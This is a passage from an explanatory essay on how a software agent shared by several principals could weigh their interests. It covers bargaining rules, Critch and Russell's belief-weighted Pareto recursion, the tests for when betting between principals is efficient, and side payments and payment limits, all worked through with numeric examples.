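| Rule | Expected utilities if they agree after the toss | Expected utilities if they agree before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.3 on Alice | 200 and 50 | 200 and 50 |
| Nash | 125 and 50 | 200 and 50 |
| Egalitarian | 65 and 65 | 80 and 80 |
| Perles–Maschler | 125 and 50 | 150 and 62.5 |

*Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (1982) shows that the axioms behind the super-additive rule contradict each other when there are three parties, so an agent shared by a team of users couldn't rely on it.

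The relative utilitarian rule, which adds utilities after rescaling them, is a partial exception to the timing problem. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018) derives the rule from a weaker form of linearity and reports that, unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, it is efficient when the parties face a lottery over future bargaining problems. This holds if each side's best possible gain is the same in every problem, because the weights then don't change, but it can fail otherwise. If a coin decides whether Alice and Bob face the original three plans or next year's project, in which Bob's best gain is much smaller, the rule picks the compromises, plans B and E. Both sides would again do better with plan D in one case and a coin toss between B and C in the other.

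### Keeping to the plan

The early Nash deal in the coin example leaves Bob with nothing in the high state, where fresh bargaining would get him $50. He will then want to renegotiate, and if the deal still needs his consent, he loses nothing by refusing. Alice has the same reason to reopen the deal in the low state. If both expect this, the early deal is worthless and they are back to 125 and 50.

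Partial commitment recovers part of the gain. Suppose a side that breaks the deal incurs a $20 penalty, and the two sides then split the $100 evenly. Breaking the deal leaves that side with $30, so each side will keep to any deal that gives it at least that much. The best such deal under the Nash rule gives Alice $70 in the high state and $30 in the low state, for expected utilities of 155 for Alice and 50 for the other side. Until the penalty reaches $50, each additional dollar adds 1.5 to Alice's expected utility.

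Decision theorists have studied the same problem for a single person whose preferences violate independence. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) contrasts two approaches. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want later and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out. A resolute chooser, an idea from the philosopher Edward McClennen, picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, treating its present and future selves as cooperating partners. Sophisticated choice is credible without commitment, but it can lead to plans worse than others available at the start. Resolute choice avoids this loss, but the agent needs some way to make its later selves comply. It also can't find its plan just by working backward from the last decision, because the best later choice depends on what might have happened instead.

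A shared software agent could be resolute if its designers made it record the agreed policy and ignore later requests to change it. That would bind the agent but not its principals, so Bob could still switch it off in the high state or refuse to hand over the money. Maximizing a fixed weighted sum doesn't solve this problem either. It gives the agent no reason of its own to reopen the decision, but Bob still gets nothing and has the same reason to back out. Separate agents need more than a recorded policy, because each must believe that the other will keep its promise after the coin has landed.

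Both sides must also be able to see the coin. If only Alice knows how much she values money, she will report the high value every time and take the whole $100. An agent that can't reopen a deal also can't correct it. If the couple had committed to Atlanta after mistaking an 8% chance of the California job for an 80% chance, they couldn't change the decision when they found the error.

### Rational arbitrators

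Some economists think the coin toss isn't worth defending. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, calls a bargaining solution rational if some expected utility maximizer could rank its choices highest. This standard is fairly lenient, because the agent's preferences may vary with the feasible set, but neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule meets it.

Peitler tests rules with two conditions. First, allowing lotteries should never remove an outcome the rule would choose without them. Second, if a rule chooses two outcomes when lotteries are available, it must also choose every lottery between them. Suppose either side can get up to 1, but only one of them can get more than 0.5. Without lotteries, Peitler's version of the Nash rule picks (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). With lotteries, it picks only the midpoint, (0.75, 0.75), which violates the first condition because both earlier choices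 are dropped.

Only the relative utilitarian rule satisfies these conditions together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance and weak forms of Nash's other two axioms. The two-party proof in Peitler's 2023 draft resembles Nash's, and readers can follow it using just the three-option example.

1. **Rescale.** Divide Alice's utilities by 10 and Bob's by 8, so that each side's best outcome is worth 1. Plan B moves to (0.6, 0.625), and its sum of 1.225 is the largest available.
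2. **Build a symmetric problem with the same largest sum.** Its efficient outcomes are (1, 0.225) and (0.225, 1). By symmetry, the rule must choose both or neither, so it chooses both.
3. **Allow lotteries.** By the two conditions, the rule still chooses both outcomes and now also every lottery between them. Together these are all the efficient points, and each has a sum of 1.225.
4. **Return to the real problem.** The rescaled feasible set lies inside this larger one, and each side's best outcome is still worth 1. Peitler's weak form of independence of irrelevant alternatives applies only in such cases. It leaves the points with a sum of 1.225, and plan B is the only one.

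Peitler offers three explanations of why the coin toss seems attractive even though a rational arbitrator wouldn't prefer it. The parties may care about the procedure itself, the toss may break a tie, or it may stop a biased arbitrator from favoring a friend. To rule these out, Peitler imagines an unbiased arbitrator, parties who care only about who gets the item, and a randomizing device that sometimes destroys it. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, the arbitrator would use the device even if it destroyed the item 99% of the time, because the product of two 0.5% chances is still greater than 0. Under the relative utilitarian rule, the arbitrator would not use the device if it carried any risk of destroying the item.

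This is a serious problem for the Nash rule as an account of fairness. It is less of a problem for the rule as an account of consent, because if Bob knows that the alternative is an agent that gives Alice the machine, even a 0.5% chance is better for him than nothing. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. But arbitrators usually have to determine who is right under a contract, whereas neither Alice nor Bob is wrong about anything.

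The relative utilitarian rule has trouble with consent too, because all efficient divisions of a dollar tie under it. Peitler shows that no negotiating procedure can have exactly the rule's choices as its equilibria. Such a procedure would need one equilibrium in which Alice gets the whole dollar and another in which Bob does. Each may then play their strategy from the equilibrium they prefer, which leaves both with nothing. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this outcome is also an equilibrium, even though the rule would not choose it.

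### Bargaining between possible values

*Geometric UDT*, an essay on updateless decision theory (UDT), proposes a way to use the Nash product without violating expected utility theory. In its example, the bargaining parties are two hypotheses about what humans value.

Suppose an AI's designers think it equally likely that humans value puppies or rainbows, and the AI can learn which is true soon after they switch it on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Either is worth 0 if humans value the other. The best policy is to find out and make the right thing, which has an expected value of 95.

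The result changes if each hypothesis also assigns value to what the AI would have done had the other hypothesis been true. The essay calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors." If humans value rainbows, always making rainbows is now worth 200, because the rainbows count in both cases. Its expected value is therefore 100, compared with 90 for always making puppies and still 95 for finding out first. An updateless agent therefore makes rainbows whatever it learns about humans.

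The essay's remedy is to treat the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. The disagreement point is the policy of an agent that learns from evidence, and the agent maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that policy. In this example, learning gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100, and neither can gain unless the other loses. The agent therefore keeps learning, which gives up 5 in expected value by its designers' original odds.

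Since the chosen policy is Pareto optimal, it also maximizes expected utility for some other set of odds, here 10/19 for puppies and 9/19 for rainbows. The agent bargains once and then maximizes a weighted sum, so it satisfies independence. But at these odds every efficient policy ties, including always making rainbows, so maximizing expected utility isn't enough to make the agent learn. Dividing $100 presents the same difficulty because its frontier is also flat.

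A commenter on the essay argued that if both hypotheses are nosy, always making rainbows is correct, because rainbows take fewer resources to make and it doesn't matter which hypothesis is true. The reply was that this would be an avoidable catastrophe if humans turned out to value puppies. The disagreement is over whether the designers should act on the probabilities they assign to the hypotheses or guard against a catastrophe under either one.

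The proposal fails when two of the parties have exactly opposite utilities, so that whatever one gains the other loses. Suppose the puppy and rainbow hypotheses could each gain 10 from a trade, but two other hypotheses are opposed in this way. Any change acceptable to everyone leaves the opposed pair's gains at 0. The product of the four gains is then 10 × 10 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as with no trade, so the agent is indifferent to a deal that would help two parties and harm nobody. A shared agent serving four firms would have this problem if two of them were fighting over a fixed sum.

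The problem gets worse if the agent considers a very broad range of hypotheses, as machine learning systems often do. When every possible utility function has an exact opposite in the set, no change is acceptable under all of them. The essay suggests requiring agreement only from a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes what humans value, but it leaves open how to choose that coalition.

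## What if the principals disagree about the facts?

So far, Alice and Bob have agreed on how likely each event is. If they disagree, each may want a shared agent to favor their own interests in the circumstances they consider likely, and both can expect to gain from such a deal. An agent that gives each principal's utility a fixed weight can't carry out this deal.

### A bet on a cake

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake neither of them has seen yet. The robot can cut the cake in half or give all of it to one of them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the color, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green.

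An even split gives each of them 20. Suppose they agree instead that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to the split. A fair coin toss for the whole cake would be worth only 15 to each.

The policy is a bet, which Critch and Russell compare to two people betting $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer affects nothing else the bettors do, but whoever holds the stakes needs to know it to pay the winner.

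Suppose the robot waits until it has seen the cake and then maximizes a weighted sum, with a weight of *r* on Alice and 1 − *r* on Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*r*, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*). Alice gets everything if *r* is above 2/3, Bob gets everything if it is below 1/3, and they split the cake if it is in between. None of these scores depends on the cake's color, so the robot can respond to color only when breaking ties. At *r* = 2/3, for example, it could give Alice the whole cake if it is red and split it if it is green. Alice would then expect 29 and Bob 18. At *r* = 1/3, it could give Bob the whole cake if it is green and split it if it is red, which would swap those expectations. Tossing a fair coin between these two policies gives each side 23.5, which is the most they can both get under fixed weights but less than 27.

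### Weights that follow the evidence

The bet does maximize a weighted sum if the robot chooses its whole policy before seeing the cake and uses each principal's own probabilities. With equal weights, the bet scores 27 and the even split 20. To carry out this policy one decision at a time, the robot has to update the weights as it learns, multiplying each principal's weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the robot has seen. If the cake is red, the calculation is as follows.

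| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to red | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| New weight, scaled to add up to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Alice's new weight is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake. If the cake is green, the weights are reversed and Bob gets it.

Critch and Russell's main theorem extends this to any sequence of observations and actions. At each step, the agent chooses the action that maximizes

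*w*₁ P₁(*o* | *a*) E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ P₂(*o* | *a*) E₂[*U*₂].

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the starting weights, and P₁(*o* | *a*) is the probability that Alice's original beliefs gave to everything the agent has observed, given the actions it took. E₁[*U*₁] is the utility Alice should now expect from the action, according to her own beliefs updated on those observations. Bob's terms work the same way. The expected utilities depend on what the agent will do later, so the formula is a recursion that starts from the last decision and works backward. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it follows this recursion for some pair of starting weights. (If one weight is zero, the agent must also break ties in that side's favor.)

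The proof starts from the fact that every point on the frontier of a convex set maximizes some weighted sum. It then uses an imaginary setup in which a hidden coin, biased according to the starting weights, decides whether the agent is in a world that works as Alice believes, where only her utility counts, or one that works as Bob believes, where only his counts. The best policy in this setup also maximizes the weighted sum. An agent following it would use Bayes' rule to update its estimate of which way the coin fell, and those estimates are the shifting weights. If Alice and Bob give every observation the same probability, the weights never change, which is Harsanyi's case.

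*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) calls the result a little counterintuitive, because the better forecaster gains influence over the agent's goals as well as its predictions. The weights shift because Alice and Bob both prefer that deal to one with fixed weights, not as a reward for merit.

Even a small disagreement can eventually give one principal nearly all the weight. Suppose Alice gives each month a 60% chance of high demand and Bob gives it 40%. Each month of high demand multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.5, and each month of low demand divides it by 1.5. After ten more high months than low ones, the ratio has grown by a factor of about 58. If the true chance were 51%, both forecasts would be poor, but Alice would still end up with nearly all the weight in the long run.

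### The starting weights

The theorem describes all the efficient policies, including ones that serve only one side. The cake example has five, not counting lotteries between them.

| Starting weight on Alice | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Bob gets it | Bob gets it | 0 | 30 |
| 0.05 to 0.18 | They split it | Bob gets it | 18 | 29 |
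| 0.18 to 0.82 | Alice gets it | Bob gets it | 27 | 27 |
| 0.82 to 0.95 | Alice gets it | They split it | 29 | 18 |
| Above 0.95 | Alice gets it | Alice gets it | 30 | 0 |

Alice and Bob still have to choose among these rows, and can use any of the bargaining rules to do so. If failing to agree means no cake, the Nash rule picks the middle row because its product is 729, compared with 522 for the rows next to it.

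Critch says Pareto optimality isn't an adequate solution by itself and lists what a full negotiation framework would need. Like fixed weights, the recursion doesn't account for what each side could get without a deal, and it can't single out a point on a flat stretch of the frontier. To address the second problem, Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves.

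### Two goals on a frozen lake

Nishant Desai, with Critch and Russell, built an agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). Their method combines the two principals' outlooks into one decision problem with a hidden variable, like the coin in the proof. Existing algorithms can solve this problem, and the researchers used one that approximates the best policy from a sample of 331 of the agent's possible beliefs.

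In one test, an agent moved across a grid representing a frozen lake. Principal 1 wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that it would slip to a different square on 20% of moves.

In the first test, the ice was not slippery. The agent set out for goal 2 but turned toward goal 1 by the ninth frame, after eight successful moves in a row. Principal 2's model gave those eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so Principal 1's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In the second test, the ice was slippery and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. It is dangerous for a principal to claim complete certainty because a weight of zero can never increase again.

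The researchers also estimated what the losing principal would expect at each step by running 100 simulations based on that principal's own beliefs. In the first test, Principal 2's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, when they fell sharply. Until then, a single slip would have given Principal 2 full control, and Principal 2 still believed slips were common. In the second test, Principal 1 no longer expected to gain anything after one move.

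A principal who loses a bet like this may be tempted to quit. Critch and Russell say that such bets help only if the principals remain willing to uphold the contract after losing, which is the same problem as renegotiation.

### Beliefs that principals share, hide or misstate

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob each know what the other believes, know that the other knows it, and so on, and that neither wants to revise their beliefs further. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical. If Alice learns that Bob is 90% sure of green, she should wonder whether he has seen the cake.

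*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives an example of what can go wrong if people haven't yet learned from each other. In an urn, 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Alice and Bob each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Someone then asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. If both drew white, each says 10%, because the total is even only if the other drew white too. But anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even. A robot that simply adopted their shared forecast would find no disagreement and would act as if the chance of an even total were 10%.

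Alice and Bob could correct themselves just by hearing each other's answers. The economist Robert Aumann showed that if two people start with the same prior beliefs and their current probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. The disagreements Critch and Russell have in mind must therefore come from different priors. Two firms' forecasts often differ because each has its own data, and in that case they may do better to share the data than to bet. Critch suggests that one side could trade some of its weight for the other's information, but leaves the procedure for future work.

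The agent also needs honest reports, but a principal can sometimes gain by misreporting her beliefs. One referee of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* suggested that the method removes the incentive to cheat, since principals benefit from supplying a model that predicts well. The cake example is an exception. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob reports his beliefs honestly, but Alice claims to be only 50% sure that the cake is red. If it is red, her weight rises to 0.83 and she gets all of it. If it is green, her weight falls only to 0.36, so they split it. By her real beliefs, Alice expects 29, compared with 27 if she is honest, while Bob expects 18 by his. If both pretend to be 50% sure, the weights don't change and each gets half the cake.

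Another referee doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough, or would want to. The referee also thought people often prefer a fair deal to an efficient one that favors the other side. The bet is fair in advance, but the person who gets no cake may still think it unfair.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Even if Alice and Bob are honest and stand by the bet, they want it for incompatible reasons. Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity. In his main example, a poor country could build a bridge to a rich neighbor. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end their traditional way of life, which they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organization shouldn't treat this as a reason to pay for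 it. The organization's reasons have to come from the people's own, and those contradict each other. Mongin concludes only that the agreement doesn't show the bridge is a good idea, which leaves open whether it is one.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) turn this concern into a test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it, and if there is some single probability at which they would all still prefer it, even if none of them believes that probability. In one of their examples, an entrepreneur gives her start-up a 90% chance of netting $10 million and otherwise expects to lose the $1 million it costs to launch. An investor, who puts the chance at 30%, supplies the money in return for half the profit. The deal passes because they would also both want it if they both put the chance at 90%. The deal's purpose is to move the risk to someone more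 willing to bear it.

The cake bet fails this test because no single probability would lead both principals to prefer it to an even split. Alice prefers the bet only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. The even split is therefore not inferior to the bet under this test, and principals who dislike betting can keep their weights fixed without being inefficient in this narrower sense. However, the bet would pass if the alternative were no cake at all.

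*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test, in which everyone must expect to gain whichever person's beliefs are used. The start-up passes this test too, because even at a 30% chance of success, the investor expects to make $0.8 million and the entrepreneur has nothing to lose.

### The case for letting them bet

Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, asks why anyone should stop two consenting adults from betting if nobody else gets hurt. He sees beliefs and tastes as equally personal, and points out that we can't tell them apart from choices alone. Alice chooses as if she were 90% sure of red. She would make the same choices if she gave both colors even odds but enjoyed red cake nine times as much as green. If Bob enjoyed green cake nine times as much as red, the bet would pass Gilboa and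 colleagues' test at a shared probability of 50%.

This is a strong objection to a regulator who sees only trades, but it matters less for a shared agent that can ask its principals what they expect and why. Gilboa and colleagues note that we ask experts for probabilities but not for advice on what our tastes should be. If someone shows Alice a photograph of a green cake, she ought to change her forecast, and she may then lose interest in the bet.

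Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, defend betting with a proof. They ask a regulator to meet three conditions:

- It approves any trade between people with the same beliefs.
- If it approves several unrelated trades of this kind separately, it approves them together.
- If it approves two unrelated trades together, it approves each one alone.

Only a regulator that allows every voluntary trade meets all three conditions. To see why, suppose Ann and Bill each have $1 and want to bet it on the price of oil, because Ann expects a high price and Bill a low one. Cai shares Ann's belief but would be nearly broke if the price were low. Djal shares Bill's belief but would be nearly broke if it were high. Ann can insure Cai, and Bill can insure Djal. Each pair agrees on the probabilities, so the regulator approves both trades, and approves them as a package.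 But the package gives everyone the same payments as if Ann had bet against Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. By the third condition, the regulator must also approve Ann and Bill's bet alone.

The third condition is the easiest to reject, since it allows the regulator to drop Cai and Djal, the people whose need for insurance justified the trades. But the proof reveals a problem with Gilboa and colleagues' test, which violates the second condition. Ann gains only if the chance of a high price is above 1/2, and Bill only if it is below 1/2, so the test rejects the combined package even though each insurance deal passes separately. An agent with many principals could have the same problem whenever it combines their deals.

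### Planners with beliefs of their own

Economists usually ask whether a planner can respect people's unanimous preferences and also maximize expected utility, using one set of probabilities and one utility function. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts earlier theorems showing that if people's beliefs differ, such a planner must give one person a kind of dictatorship. In Mongin's version, the planner has to adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. The 2025 paper proves a similar impossibility for a broader class of preferences.

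Critch and Russell's robot avoids the dictatorship because the value it places on each person's cake depends on the color. With equal starting weights, it acts as if red and green were equally likely and as if it had values that neither principal holds, with Alice's cake mattering nine times as much as Bob's if the color is red, and the reverse if it is green.

Other recent work drops the assumption that people have exact probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura's *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies people who consider a range of probabilities plausible and may decline to rank some options. It shows that requiring a group to also respect unanimity among people who haven't expressed an opinion leads to a severe impossibility, which it traces to spurious unanimity even when everyone has the same range of beliefs. The cake example shows how this could happen. If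 Alice and Bob both consider any chance of red from 10% to 90% plausible, neither can rule out that the bet is better for them than the split. But Alice is thinking of the high end and Bob of the low end, and no single probability makes the bet better for both. Under a weaker principle that avoids the impossibility, the group keeps considering every combination of its members' plausible beliefs. A companion paper, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), applies the approach to people who have several possible utility functions instead.

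Vague beliefs also complicate the test for bets. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that requiring a single shared probability may be too narrow for people who don't have exact probabilities.

The recursion also does not use the agent's own forecast. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) considers a decision maker who relies on experts with different priors. If the experts value an option equally but for conflicting reasons, the decision maker may reasonably doubt all of them and choose something safer. Respecting their unanimity makes more sense when the decision maker has good reason to trust the panel. A capable agent could face this choice with Alice and Bob. If it knew that the chance of red was 50%, it would expect the bet to be worth 15 to each of them and the split 20. It could tell them so before they signed, and they might choose the split. If it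 waited until the cake arrived and split it anyway, it would be taking half the cake from whoever had won the bet.

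## What changes when the parties can pay each other?

In the three-option example, Bob could get Alice to accept plan C only by offering her a chance of some other plan. If he could pay her instead, the two firms should carry out whichever plan earns the most in total, and they would need to bargain only over how to divide the money. Many AI agents don't meet the assumptions behind this result. For instance, an agent may have a spending limit or no authority to pay anyone.

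Suppose both firms value the plans only for the money they bring in. Each of Alice's points is worth $1 and each of Bob's $3.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Plan B | $6 | $15 | $21 |
| Plan C | $0 | $24 | $24 |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Without payments, the Nash rule still picks plan B, because changing the units doesn't affect its choice. With payments, it picks plan C and has Bob pay Alice $12, so each gains $12.

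### What transferable utility requires

Utility is transferable when the parties share a resource that each of them values linearly, each has enough of it for any payment they might agree on, and promises to pay are enforceable. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, separate two assumptions behind this idea. One concerns preferences. If a party receives *m* dollars along with outcome *x*, its utility must have the form

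*U*(*x*, *m*) = *u*(*x*) + *m*,

where *u*(*x*) is the value of the outcome in dollars and *m* is negative for whoever pays. The other assumption concerns the rules, which must permit payments.

Either assumption can hold without the other. In one of Kaneko and Wooders' examples, three people choose between two proposals by majority vote. The first proposal is worth 10 to each of two voters and nothing to the third. The second is worth 15 to the third voter and nothing to the others. If the first proposal passed and the first two voters each paid the third 5, the three would end up with 5, 5 and 10. If the rules forbid such payments, the only possible results are 10, 10 and 0 or 0, 0 and 15, regardless of how the voters value money.

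The formula also requires that, for each party, some sum of money can make up for the difference between any two outcomes, and that this sum doesn't depend on how much money the party already has. When outcomes are uncertain, each party must also be indifferent between a gamble and its average payout. These conditions are most plausible when the payments are small compared with the parties' incomes.

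The term "transferable utility" is slightly misleading, because the parties transfer money. We can't infer from Bob's willingness to pay $9 to move from plan B to plan C whether a dollar does him as much good as it does Alice.

### Agreement on the plan, bargaining over the split

Every dollar Bob pays Alice adds 1 to her utility and subtracts 1 from his. Under plan C, they can therefore reach any pair of utilities that adds up to 24. No other plan allows a higher total, so the Pareto frontier is a straight line. If they had agreed on plan B with any payment, switching to plan C would give them another $3 to share.

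Linear aggregation works well for choosing the plan. With equal weights on each side's dollars, the sum is highest under plan C, which is the right plan. But as in the $100 example, no choice of weights makes the agent prefer a compromise on the split.

Bargaining rules can settle the split, and with side payments several of them give the same one. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* points out that when the frontier is flat, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both maximize the total gain and divide it equally. The egalitarian rule gives the same result. If Bob could earn $6 without a deal, Alice would get $9 and Bob $15.

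Money would also change the outcome of Nash's example of Bill and Jack, who gain 12 and 5 by barter. If those numbers were dollars, Bill would keep the ball, which he values more than Jack does, and pay Jack $5, so each would gain $9. *Nash bargaining example* uses the case to show that money can raise the total gain and make the result fairer.

Some people think an equal split is unfair. In the main example in *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a different Alice and Bob must divide 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a penny, and Bob for $10 million. Without payments, the Nash rule gives them 50 tokens each. With payments, Bob takes all the tokens and gives Alice $500 million. One commenter objected that Alice would get the same amount if she could exchange tokens as profitably as Bob, so his ability earns him nothing extra. Another argued that Alice shouldn't expect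 more than $1, the most she could make from the tokens herself. The author replied that Alice and Bob are in symmetric positions because they can get the billion dollars only if both agree, but that Bob should recover anything he spent to acquire his ability before they split the money.

In the three-option example, payments raise the total from $21 to $24 but reduce Bob's gain from $15 to $12. But if the firms first settled on plan B and treated it as their new fallback, switching to plan C would add only $3, and dividing that equally would give Alice $7.50 and Bob $16.50. Bob would therefore like to discuss payments only after they have chosen a plan, while Alice would like to negotiate everything at once.

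### The hot-dog vendors

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) applies the idea to a situation where the two sides don't have to sign a joint plan. Each day, two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

| Vendor 1, vendor 2 | Profits | Average profit | Half of vendor 1's lead |
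|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | $120, $40 | $80 | $40 |
| Airport, beach | $240, $200 | $220 | $20 |
| Beach, airport | $600, $80 | $340 | $260 |
| Beach, beach | $300, $100 | $200 | $100 |

Each vendor makes more at the beach whatever the other does. Without an agreement, both go there and make $300 and $100.

If they can make binding agreements but can't pay each other, they should always go to different places, and they only have to decide who gets the beach. With $300 and $100 as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin each day, which gives them $420 and $140 on average.

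If the vendors can pay each other, vendor 1 should always have the beach, because they then make $680 in total, compared with $440 when vendor 2 has it. This is $280 more than the $400 they would make without cooperating. Splitting that gain equally leaves vendor 1 with $440 and vendor 2 with $240, so vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160 a day.

Kalai and Kalai also derive this result by splitting the game into two simpler ones. In the cooperative game, both vendors receive the average profit, so they want the same thing. In the competitive game, vendor 1 receives half of its lead over vendor 2, and vendor 2 loses the same amount. If *A* and *B* are the two vendors' profits, the split is

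(*A*, *B*) = ((*A* + *B*)/2, (*A* + *B*)/2) + ((*A* − *B*)/2, (*B* − *A*)/2).

The best result in the cooperative game is $340 each, with vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport. In the competitive game, vendor 1 tries to increase its lead and vendor 2 tries to reduce it. Both choose the beach, and half of vendor 1's lead is $100. Adding this amount to vendor 1's $340 and subtracting it from vendor 2's gives them $440 and $240, respectively. This division is called the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. The vendors carry out the cooperative plan and use the competitive game only to calculate the payment. In other games, however, that calculation can reward a player's ability to threaten the other.

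The coco value is the only rule for such two-player games that satisfies five axioms. The players must reach the highest possible total. A player who would get more than the other in every outcome must end up with more. Adding a fixed bonus to one player's payoff in every outcome must raise that player's result by exactly the bonus. A new option that only mixes existing ones must change nothing, and no new option may hurt the player who gains it.

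The last axiom can lead to surprising payments. In Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), two neighbors share a lawn. If exactly one waters it, that neighbor gains 1 and the other gains 5. The coco value is 3 each, so whoever waters receives a payment of 2. If the second neighbor's sprinkler breaks, the first would still gain 1 by watering for free, so the second could refuse to pay and hope to get 5. But the coco value is still 3 each. Kalai and Kalai defend this by observing that if a broken sprinkler raised its owner's payoff, each neighbor would want to break theirs first. They concede that the payment seems unfair if the first neighbor owns the lawn and the second just likes looking at it.

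### A limit on what an agent may pay

A principal might limit how much its agent can pay. Suppose Bob's agent may pay at most $4. Myerson notes in *Fictitious-Transfer Solutions in Cooperative Game Theory* that we can treat payments as additional options in a game without transferable utility, which makes this case easy to work out. With a $4 payment, Plan B gives Alice $10 and Bob $11, and Plan C gives Alice $4 and Bob $20.

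Neither is the best compromise, so the agents mix them by lottery. If *p* is the chance of plan B, Alice expects 4 + 6*p* and Bob expects 20 − 9*p*. The Nash product is

(4 + 6*p*)(20 − 9*p*) = 80 + 84*p* − 54*p*²,

which is largest at *p* = 84/108 = 7/9. The solution is therefore a 7/9 chance of plan B and a 2/9 chance of plan C, with Bob paying $4 either way. Alice expects $8.67 and Bob $13, for a total of $21.67. The lottery does part of the work that a larger payment would have done, but at a cost, because most of the time the firms carry out a plan that earns $3 less than the best one.

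The same method gives the result for other limits.

| Most Bob's agent may pay | Deal under the Nash rule | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Plan B | $6 | $15 | $21 |
| $2 | Plan B, Bob pays $2 | $8 | $13 | $21 |
| $4 | Plan B (7/9) or C (2/9), Bob pays $4 | $8.67 | $13 | $21.67 |
| $10 | Plan C, Bob pays $10 | $10 | $14 | $24 |
| $12 or more | Plan C, Bob pays $12 | $12 | $12 | $24 |

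A limit of $2 moves money from Bob to Alice without raising the total. A limit of $10 keeps the total at its maximum and gives Bob $2 more than he would get without a limit. Like the neighbor with the broken sprinkler, Bob can gain from being unable to do something. He does best if his agent can't pay at all, although that costs the two firms $3 between them.

This works only if Alice's agent believes the limit. If Bob can raise it with one message, Alice's agent should ask him to. A shared agent could also decline to treat a limit Bob chose for himself as fixed, but it would then need a way to tell such limits from real shortages of cash.

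Kaneko and Wooders warn that models with transferable utility can hide budget limits, especially when a solution requires large groups to cooperate. Such a model may require one party to pay more than it could ever afford.

### What money can't settle

An engineer and a chief executive who share an assistant can't normally buy each other's consent, and neither can two departments of a government. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests that the principals of a shared agent could compensate each other with weight, meaning influence over the agent's later decisions. Critch and Russell's robot already shifts weight between principals when one forecasts better than the other. But influence is a poor substitute for money, because its value depends on which decisions come up later and need not be linear in the amount transferred.

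Other agents have money but negotiate over things they may not sell. Suppose plan C required Alice's firm, a clinic, to hand over patient records. Including it in the dollar table implies that some payment could make up for this. If the clinic has a legal duty to its patients, no payment to the clinic can make up for breaching it, and the agents should remove plan C before they calculate totals. The patients also have interests at stake, though they aren't parties to the negotiation. The hot-dog vendors might have a legal problem too, since competition law often forbids rivals to divide up a market.

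Attitudes to risk matter too. Shubik (1966), in *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, recalls Daniel Bernoulli's argument about a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 for heads on the first toss and doubles with each further toss. Someone who valued money linearly should pay any price to play, because the average prize is infinite. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of the prize would value the game at only $4. Linear utility is therefore a poor assumption over large ranges, though it may be good enough for a $24 deal.

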